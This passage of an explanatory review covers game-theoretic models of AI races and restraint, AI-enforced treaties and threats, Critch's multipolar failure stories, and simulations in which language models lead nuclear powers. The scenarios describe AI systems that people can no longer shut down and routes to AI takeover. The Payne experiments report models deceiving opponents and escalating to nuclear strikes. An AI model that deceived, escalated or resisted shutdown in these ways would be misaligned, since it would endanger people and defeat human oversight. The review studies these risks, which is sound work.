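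Roussel and colleagues present their model as going beyond *Racing to the Precipice* because it lets the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of victory. But the two models' payoffs are the same except for scale, with enmity equal to W/(1 + C), so fearing a catastrophe more has the same effect as minding a rival's victory less. The real novelty is that states choose between pausing and racing instead of adjusting their safety level in small steps.

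A "pause" in this model is also more attractive than a real moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still wins, but without any danger. This describes slow, perfectly safe development better than it describes a ban, which would deny everyone the benefits of superintelligence while it lasted.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control, C, has risen since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but C represents how a government would weigh catastrophe against the benefits of a safe victory, and nobody has measured that for the US or Chinese government.

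Other models produce similar bands with different boundaries. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a case in which two players must each be always safe or always unsafe. Both will be unsafe if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%. From 52% to 92%, mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both stable, and above that only mutual safety is. The boundaries are so high partly because a player who races alone and avoids disaster earns about twice as much as each of two safe players. A band in which assurance can work seems to be a common feature of these games, but its position depends on payoffs that modellers choose.

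### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons to oppose one. Advocates of racing believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. But to benefit from winning, a state would have to avoid an attack by frightened rivals, keep control of a system stronger than any army, and stop the few people in command of it from seizing power at home. If a state had an 80% chance of doing each of these, it would have only a 51% chance of doing all three.

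Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China would both prefer mutual restraint to a race, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. They acknowledge that a state might still race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so racing looks less risky. But if inspections cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be safer.

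Whether a situation is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether a state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone against a rival that holds back. The danger of a mutual race does not settle this, since such a race can be terrible in either case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the distinction by moving from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma in three steps.

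The first change to the game lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because AI could bring several largely independent catastrophes. These include a takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical safety research would not remove all of these, and legislation and diplomacy cannot speed up to match a race. Racing also undermines safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, and a test that finds a model dangerous achieves little if nobody can stop the model's release. With this change alone, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

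Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals may stay too close behind the leader for it to dominate them. A state whose rival holds back is now indifferent between racing and holding back. Finally, they complete the trust dilemma by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation on safety, verification and enforcement would bring its own benefits.

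Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, not their size, but an advocate of racing would dispute that order. A government that was confident of controlling its AI and keeping its lead could reasonably leave the value of racing alone at 4, and one that expected a treaty to achieve little could leave mutual restraint at 3. The case against racing is persuasive for governments that see large dangers even in an unopposed victory, but much weaker for others.

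### If a rival will not stop

The best argument for racing is that a careful actor who stops may hand the lead to a careless one. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument can also rest on safety alone. Suppose a careful developer's AI would cause a catastrophe 5% of the time and a careless developer's 30% of the time, and the careful developer has an 80% chance of finishing first. The risk of catastrophe is then 10% if both continue and 30% if the careful developer stops.

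*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this worry with a model of a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with letting a rival go first, so even extreme fear of ruin need not slow the race. In the model, verification slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side might try to break out.

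The cancellation works only if the rival will go ahead anyway and with the same danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same. In their trust dilemma, suppose B has a 50% chance of holding back if A holds back, but only a 20% chance if A races. A's expected payoff is then 2.5 from holding back and 1.4 from racing.

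The reason the rival is careless also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut safety only because they have competitors. If one of two teams withdraws, the other is certain to win, so it gains nothing from taking risks and takes full precautions. The 30% risk in the example above applies to a rival that stays careless even without competition. The careful developer might also become less careful in a race. If pressure raised its own risk from 5% to 25%, the overall risk with both racing would be 26%, only slightly better than the 30% if the careful developer stopped.

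In Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race. If the frontrunner pauses alone, the chance falls to about 6% because only a victory by the laggard is dangerous. The pause makes everyone safer but triples the frontrunner's own chance of losing. A unilateral pause looks much better here than in the example of the careful developer because both states are equally dangerous when they race and a state that pauses can still win.

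### Restraint over time

If countries decide only once, neither can respond to the other's cheating. Abraham and colleagues also model a race that repeats in rounds until AGI arrives. Each country holds back as long as the other has, and after any breach both accelerate for good, a strategy known as a grim trigger. A country that cheats gets a head start for one round and then faces a dangerous race. With the numbers used earlier and c = 1, a single decision is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, mutual restraint is stable as long as AGI has less than about a 42% chance of arriving in any one round, assuming neither country gains or loses anything from its choices before AGI arrives.

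A round lasts as long as it takes to notice a breach and react. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any year, restraint holds when each country can detect a breach within a year, but fails when detection takes two years, because the chance of AGI arriving during a round rises to 51%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the continuing risk is a constant λ, there are three cases:

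- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, they may both race or both keep pace with safety research.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is stable and an unconditional race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because companies that keep pace with it give up little growth. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger and makes restraint less of a sacrifice.

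Even in the low-risk case, companies that race forever under a constant risk will almost certainly meet disaster eventually, but they discount distant profits enough to accept this. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that companies count only their own lost profits. Restraint would be easier if companies cared about anyone else's losses.

Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can keep new models internal for a while can cheat and build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, restraint can collapse if this delay is too long. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest, but teams in their model choose only once, so knowledge only shows each team how much risk it needs to take. When rivals can respond to each other, knowledge also lets them punish a breach.

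### More parties, and what the models leave out

Most of these games have two players. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, explains why more players can strengthen the temptation to cheat. Suppose cheating gains a party 1 and does total harm of 3, shared equally by all parties. With two parties, a party that cheats suffers 1.5 of the harm, so it is better off complying. With five, it suffers only 0.6, so it is better off cheating. This reasoning fits limited accidents better than human extinction, since every party would suffer the full harm of extinction however many parties there were.

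Agreements that need every party's compliance also have a weakest-link problem. If each party complies independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with two parties, 59% with five and 35% with ten. For ten parties to reach 90%, each would have to be about 99% reliable. The arithmetic is the same as in the unilateralist's curse, although here a party may defect for gain rather than because it misjudges the danger.

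A state may then race because it doubts that all the others will comply. In the trust dilemma above, a state holds back if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above one third. Suppose the same payoffs apply to a larger group in which a single racer spoils the agreement, and each member is 90% likely to comply. In a group of ten, a member can be 39% confident that the other nine will all comply, so it holds back. In a group of twelve, that confidence falls to 31%, so it races.

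Signatories' compliance is unlikely to be independent. Shared inspections could make them all more reliable, while one visible breach could lead several to withdraw. Some breaches would also be harmless because the signatory lacks enough chips for a dangerous project. If each of ten signatories independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 35%, but if only two have enough chips, the chance that both of them comply is 81%. The existing powers therefore have an interest in keeping their number small. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to race games could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

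The models that offer only two choices leave out partial compliance. A government might honour most of an agreement but hide one project, or raise its safety standards without slowing down. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding this last option to their model. A grim trigger is poorly suited to minor breaches, because ending the whole agreement over one would hurt the honest side. Each side may therefore test how much the other will overlook.

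The models also treat each state as a single person with stable preferences. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American ruling party faces a presidential election every four years and may put short-term power ahead of the country's long-term interest. A leader who wants restraint may also be unable to ratify a treaty or control the country's AI companies. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 90% chance that the leader is sincere, a 60% chance that a sincere leader can deliver restraint, and a 60% chance that the next government will continue the policy. Multiplying these gives the rival only 32% confidence in restraint, just below the one third it needs to hold back, so it races. Two governments in this position would race even if both wanted to hold back.

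## Whether interests would drift apart, and whether AI would ease bargaining

In race models, hostile rivals accept more danger than friendly ones, but the modeller decides how hostile they are. The models therefore leave open whether real AI powers' interests would diverge, though people who expect cooperation to get harder often assume they would. Several developments could push interests apart, although some would mainly change who has the stronger bargaining position. But AI might help rivals reach and keep agreements, which could make up for wider differences.

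### What might push the powers apart

Trade gives countries a stake in each other's prosperity. If AI and robots can do every job at home, a country has less reason to buy what foreign workers make cheaply. In Fearon's bargaining model, lost trade is one of the costs of war. Suppose war would cost each side 20% of the disputed prize, and half of that cost is lost trade. If the two countries no longer benefit from trading with each other, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war shrinks from 40% of the prize to 20%.

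Trade may also keep values similar. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that globalisation may have rewarded moral conformity because conformity eases trade and lowers the risk of war. Automation replaces labour but not raw materials or specialised factories. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a small number of plants make nearly all high-end AI chips. AI powers could therefore depend on foreign suppliers for a long time, so the argument from trade is probably the weakest argument that interests would diverge.

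Unequal growth is a more serious worry. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a toy example of two economies on the same growth path, with one slightly ahead. Steady growth would keep the ratio between them constant, but growth in the example keeps accelerating, so the leader goes from about 20 times the follower's size to 150 times in one period. Authoritarian countries might also outgrow democracies by saving more or ignoring environmental rules. Unequal growth creates the motive for preventive war by shifting bargaining power, even though it doesn't make countries want different things.

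Rulers may also come to depend less on their citizens. Even dictators now need officials and soldiers, who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this check. Suppose again that each country would lose the equivalent of 20% of the prize by going to war, but that each ruler feels only a quarter of that loss. The range of settlements that both rulers prefer to war is only 10% of the prize.

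However, two rulers with few people to satisfy may find it easier to make a deal. *Freeing Thucydides*, a post on LessWrong, warns that if AI systems are loyal to leaders rather than countries, the leaders of the major powers could expropriate everyone else. The powers would then cooperate at their own citizens' expense.

New choices could bring out differences in values that have had little practical importance until now. Countries may have to decide whether AI systems have rights and how many of them to create. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if every AI instance had a vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts a "humanity forever" view, in which good futures stay recognisably human, with a "worthy successor" view, in which they are radically different from humanity today. People on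 both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes but may disagree deeply about what should come next.

Space could cause conflict even among powers with identical values, because they may all want the same resources. Russia increased its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better military technology, and still benefits from that land. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first power to seize resources beyond Earth could come to dominate the others without fighting them.

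Finally, each power may rely on AI advisers that reflect its own aims. Forethought expects people to use superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities. It compares moral views to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions and are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. These advisers could also correct factual mistakes, which would remove some disagreements. This argument assumes that people will follow AI advice on questions of value, whereas the argument about rulers only requires AI to replace soldiers and officials.

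### Different values, the same prize, or different facts

Wanting different things can make agreement easier. Suppose two powers must divide the Moon and the asteroids. One values the Moon at 90 and the asteroids at 10, and the other has the opposite preferences. If they split the Moon and the asteroids equally, each gets 50, but if each takes what it values more, each gets 90. If both valued the Moon at 90 and the asteroids at 10, no division could give both of them more than 50.

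Forethought describes a similar trade on a larger scale. Most people might want a fairly familiar kind of utopia, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups that care about worshipping different gods would have less to trade, even though their values look more alike.

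Trade works badly when one side can't tolerate what the other wants. A power that wants no digital minds anywhere gains little from a border between itself and a power that wants to create trillions of them. The lottery suggested earlier for indivisible stakes could still settle their dispute if both accepted the result. *Freeing Thucydides* makes an exception for a power that values its rival's losses for their own sake, because war's destruction then partly benefits that power.

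Disagreement about facts can also block agreement. Two governments may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but one may refuse to limit AI because it thinks the danger is small. Offering it a larger share of the benefits might persuade it to sign, but would leave it with little reason to comply. Evidence such as safety tests that both governments accept, or forecasts from an AI system with a good public record, would help more. But evidence won't settle a dispute between two governments that correctly understand they want the same territory. They need to agree on a division and a way to enforce it.

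### Whether abundance would make compromise cheap

Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. Drexler's answer, developed in a 2024 essay of the same name, is that rivals would gain so much from a peaceful share that fighting for a larger one would rarely be worth the risk.

Suppose two powers each hold half of all resources, and one considers grabbing 90%. If the grab provokes a conflict, each power loses half of what it has. The table shows how high the chance of conflict can be before the grab stops being worthwhile.

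| How the power values resources | Today's resources | A thousand times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 46% | 7% |
| Each extra unit is worth the same | 62% | 44% |

Abundance discourages aggression much more if extra resources quickly lose their value as an actor gets richer. Most people would care far more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling an enormous fortune. But Forethought suspects that very rich actors may turn to whichever of their goals can still use more resources.

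Drexler acknowledges that leaders must foresee these gains before they choose between cooperation and conflict. Wealth also doesn't satisfy a desire to outrank others or have power over them. Drexler maintains that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but leaves the case for this to further work. Without that assumption, a power with a small share of vast wealth could still fear conquest, so abundance would do more to reduce wars fought for gain than those fought out of fear.

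Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. In its example, each country has 10 units of resources today. If one gains a decisive strategic advantage, it will have 10,000 and the other will have 1. If each country has an even chance of winning and values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000.

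The two countries would have to agree early, because an equal split appeals to both only while neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Accurate AI forecasts could therefore settle a disagreement about the facts but also remove the shared uncertainty that made a deal attractive. The deal also needs enforcement, because once one country is sure it would win, it can break the deal and take 10,000 instead of 5,000.

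### How AI could make promises binding

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI could help. Two countries could build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, or "treaty bots" could enforce it as a third party. Either would address the commitment problem directly. In the earlier example of preventive war, a treaty bot with enough force could hold the rising side to the fixed split that both sides preferred.

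AI diplomats could help when a government holds a secret it can't safely reveal. The two sides' AI diplomats could share their secrets with each other, agree on terms, report only the terms to their governments and forget the rest. But the terms can reveal a secret. In the earlier example of software hidden in a command network, a rival that expected half of the disputed prize and received a tenth would suspect something and search its own systems.

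*Freeing Thucydides* goes further and describes rivals jointly giving control of their weapons to an AI that follows agreed rules indefinitely. The American states did something similar when they handed military power to a federal government, but no rival great powers have done so. The post predicts that leaders will find this less strange once AI systems run their armies and economies. The arrangement would not need perfect trust, since rivals would only have to prefer it to a war or a decisive defeat.

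Verification is the hardest part. Inspecting an AI's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, one side might sabotage a jointly trained system, and the tools used for verification must be checked too. The post argues that rivals need only enough verification to make a deal worth the remaining risk. One commenter objects that rising stakes could make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war. The post doesn't show that AI would improve enforcement before it gave one power a decisive lead.

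Forethought discusses a less drastic arrangement in which both powers grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can see the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The parties could also give the deal an expiry date or restrict it to certain resources. But the tools for monitoring an early deal would be relatively untested.

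MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a treaty nobody can break could last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists AGI-enforced institutions among the developments that are fairly likely in our lifetimes and could have extremely long-lasting effects.

### How the same tools could make threats binding

A state that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a state irrevocably committing to retaliate against the use of weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating also hurts the state itself. This might strengthen deterrence, but the same technology would also be useful for extortion.

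In the $100 game used earlier, fighting is worth $30 to each side and an even split gives each $50. Suppose each side must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to programme its forces to attack unless it gets $60. If only one does so, the other accepts $40. If both do, they fight. In the standard solution for identical players, each makes the threat half the time, so they fight in a quarter of cases and each gets $45 on average. Both would be better off if neither could make this binding threat. If the demand is $69, they fight 90% of the time.

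Threats also favour those who care less about the harm they would cause. A group reckless enough to release an engineered disease can use it for blackmail, while a government that values its own citizens' lives can't credibly threaten to do the same. *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Even if nobody carries out such a threat, people with humane values could lose most of what they own.

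AI could enforce a treaty against extortion, but Forethought doubts that every party would accept a system that reliably prevented threats, since some would gain from making them. Forethought says it has not looked deeply into the problem, and that researchers publish little about it because spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. The case that AI would promote peace is therefore incomplete. It depends on which commitments become possible first, and on whether rivals can agree on a ban before anyone locks in a threat.

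### Whether loyal AI advisers would prevent disaster

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by Critch, includes a scenario called "Flash War" in which automatic retaliation causes a catastrophe. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons and set their systems to respond to any attack with total annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, humans make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information.

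In "Production Web", a slower story, companies adopt AI software that manages staff and negotiates deals, and those that keep humans in charge fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and supply people with cheap goods, so regulators have trouble showing that anyone has suffered harm. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

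The story ends the same way when Critch retells it with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of being bypassed. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. For example, if one person leaves a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade one member to stay away. Critch infers that making individual AI systems safe may not be enough, because competition would push the remaining ones toward the same outcome.

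The main objection is that the AI systems in these stories don't seem loyal to the people they serve. A loyal AI chief executive would warn its board that the company was heading for disaster. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Companies could keep growing and stay responsive to their owners, and protecting the conditions for human life might take only a small part of a much richer economy. Loyal AI systems could also help design an agreement to stop the process.

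Critch answers that boards may knowingly loosen their control. Suppose one company's AI executive consults its board every week while a rival's never does. The first board may decide that the meetings make the company too slow and tell the AI to act alone, even after the AI warns that it will serve the board less well. The AI follows instructions at every step. Every board might prefer that all of them kept control, but none wants to be the only one that does.

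There is a similar dispute about AI military advisers. A competent and loyal adviser should predict that hair-trigger retaliation could end in annihilation, and leaders would presumably reject the policy if they believed that prediction. But leaders might trust a system in a crisis because it had performed well elsewhere, and find out too late that it bargained badly.

Loyal and competent advisers would probably prevent disasters that nobody sees coming. They would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone sees the danger but nobody will be the first to stop the behavior that causes it, unless they also had ways to make agreements binding. The stories are therefore least plausible if AI is good at enforcing treaties, and more plausible if competition begins before treaties can be enforced.

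### How governments could lose the ability to stop

Even governments that agree to restrain AI may no longer be able to. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a regime that bans training runs above a set amount of computing. Governments would gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit and inspect one another.

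This regime has to begin before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett includes in this category any model that could help build a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few. Developers also make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted.

Better methods are also reducing the computing needed to train a model to a given capability, with estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the faster rate.

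Barnett thinks a US–China agreement could be the basis of such a regime today, with each country bringing in its allies. This gets harder if more states stop aligning with either power, or if AI development spreads to more countries, since each is another party to satisfy. War between the United States and China would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI and increase the pressure to build more advanced systems for military advantage.

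Barnett identifies fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint and maps how they affect one another. One is that states refuse inspections, and eight of the other fourteen make a refusal more likely or more damaging. Hidden chips, for example, make inspections less acceptable, and refused inspections make hidden chips harder to find. Barnett rates a refusal as reversible but the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A temporary diplomatic breakdown could therefore have permanent effects.

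These ratings are judgements, and Barnett says nobody knows where the points of no return lie. Hostile governments can also agree to verification, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Governments willing to accept less certainty, and therefore less safety, could also manage with less monitoring.

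### How the dangers could feed one another

In Bales's "polycrisis" model, AI will cause several distinct harms that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the total could be an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

The harms combine mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest. Repeated cyberattacks could use up the money and attention that governments need for other problems, much as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people might buy protection and lose interest in solutions, while disinformation could stop the public from agreeing on what is wrong.

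Unilateral deployment, great-power war and failed cooperation could reinforce each other in a way similar to Bales's model, though Bales doesn't apply the model to them. If one developer publishes a dangerous AI model, more actors can use it and any later treaty needs more parties. An attack using that AI model might look like the work of a rival state and start a war. War would end inspections and push developers to release systems with less testing, which would make another harmful deployment more likely.

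To see how much this could matter, suppose a catastrophic deployment has a 1% chance of happening each year while the powers cooperate and a 3% chance once cooperation ends. Over 20 years, the risk of such a deployment is 18% if cooperation is certain to last. If cooperation has a 5% chance of ending each year and never resumes, the risk is 29%. If that yearly chance is 10%, the risk is 34%.

A polycrisis could also end the multipolar world it began in. Bales describes a route in which a few people, companies or states use AI to gather more and more power while weakened institutions fail to stop them. Alternatively, competing groups could hand over so many decisions to AI that people lose control of society. Either outcome would make a deliberate takeover by AI easier, because the AI would already hold much of the power or face a society too disorganised to resist.

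The harms might also offset one another. Bales notes that dramatic accidents could encourage careful regulation, which would reduce other dangers from AI. Between rival powers, this would depend on whether they recognised an accident as a shared danger or mistook it for an attack.

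## Experiments with simulated crises and groups of AI agents

The payoffs in bargaining and race models are guesses about what governments want. Researchers can also gather evidence from simulations, in which they put players into an invented crisis and record what they choose. In many recent experiments the players are language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which can play far more games than officials have time for.

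### Language models as nuclear leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a widely publicised study from King's College London, reports on games in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

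Each turn has five steps:

1. Both models assess the crisis and their opponent.
2. Each predicts the other's next move.
3. Each announces an intention and privately chooses an action, which need not match.
4. The program reveals both actions at once. The side that escalated further gains territory, and a wider gap brings a larger gain.
5. Any action at the nuclear level has a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that makes it more severe. The program reveals the accident only to the side that had it, which can tell its opponent or keep quiet.

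The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. A side won outright once its territorial lead reached five points. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. Newspapers widely reported this as the models using nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but 95% is the share of games, not of decisions. Payne counts 28 choices at this level that came before a game's last turn. Even if both sides had made another one in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices, or 11%.

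The 95% also includes two actions above that level that only threaten to destroy cities. Payne reports that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games with no later strike, 81% of games still had an actual strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 twice chose a lesser action that an accident escalated to all-out war.

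Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the games' stories. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, but the games with deadlines also had more desperate stories. In one of them, each leader reads that the enemy is about to launch and that only striking first will ensure survival.

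The same problem affects the study's evidence on preventive war. In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models gave reasons for acting before the balance shifted. But the declining power's instructions already stated that looking weak would speed up its decline. The games show that language models can follow the argument for preventive war, but they don't show that governments would act on it.

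No model chose any of the eight possible concessions. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is the scoring. A side that concedes loses territory if its opponent does not concede, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no settlement can leave both better off, whereas one could in Fearon's bargaining model. Payne's game wears down both sides' forces, but it ends in mutual destruction only if both choose all-out nuclear war in the same turn. Escalation is therefore much less risky for a model that plays to win than for a real leader.

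AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a June commentary, criticises the study on other grounds. It argues that no government is likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have this authority. Political leaders also trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. The commentary argues that the greater dangers are arms races, misperception and AI-guided weapons that leave leaders less time to think. Missiles that can steer around sensors might cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

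This argument is persuasive about delegation, but Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The commentary is less convincing when it dismisses the influence of AI advice. A leader who would never blindly obey an AI system might still choose from options that it drafted, or act on its account of the enemy's actions. The commentary itself reports that AI-generated images have already fooled leaders of nuclear powers. It also repeats the mistaken claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The scoring is a better reason to discount the result, but the commentary does not discuss it.

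### How much depends on the set-up

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, they had a single model play eight countries at once for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions. All five models they tested escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers escalated most.

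In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply asked what a team would do. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences. This is a serious weakness for predicting what a particular leader would do, since the same crisis might end differently under a cautious president than under a reckless one.

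Small changes to a model's settings or instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios with a small open-weight model. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. The added instruction was under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800. These results suggest that AI advisers can be made less prone to escalate, but they also mean that the amount of escalation in such a game depends partly on how the experimenter sets up the model.

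The language of a prompt can matter as much as its wording. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the rival could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Four other models recommended one at least 83% of the time in every scenario and language. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes, so the models' answers may reflect how they play games more than what they would advise in a real crisis.

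*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. It varied the details of the scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers, without rewarding any particular answer. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers.

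| Experiment | What the model faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | A long game that rewards escalation | In up to 95% of games |
| Touchent | One move, with victory certain and no retaliation | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, with no score | Under 2% of answers |

The three figures count different things, but they differ so much that none of them can be a model's natural rate of nuclear use.

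Newer models use more sophisticated strategies in crises. In Payne's simulations, models predicted their opponents' moves and deceived them. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, which built trust. Once it moved to nuclear demonstrations or beyond, it went further than it had announced in at least 60% of cases.

The models have not become consistent, however. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers to a crisis question matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose nuclear threats or use 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the two countries' real policies, but rival governments could still get quite different advice from the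 same AI system. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested the leading models of December 2026, and their designs differ too much from the 2024 experiments to tell whether newer models are more or less warlike.

Jensen and colleagues also asked the eight models about arms control. Two of the models declined to cooperate about 70% of the time, but cooperating and refusing were the only options. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Governments usually negotiate over such conditions, so the original answers probably make the models look less cooperative than they are.

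### How groups of AI agents fail

Experiments with larger groups of agents can show what happens as the number of actors grows, which a two-player crisis can't, although they usually involve shared resources instead of weapons. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe three ways such groups can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when others do not want them to, as when competing sellers keep prices high. Hammond and colleagues point out that making each AI system loyal to its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

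In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of agents and how far their goals conflicted. They told three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write strategies that favoured either the whole group or the agent itself, and then to turn the strategies into code. Groups of 4 to 256 coded agents played three games for 20 rounds. The agents could not communicate and knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

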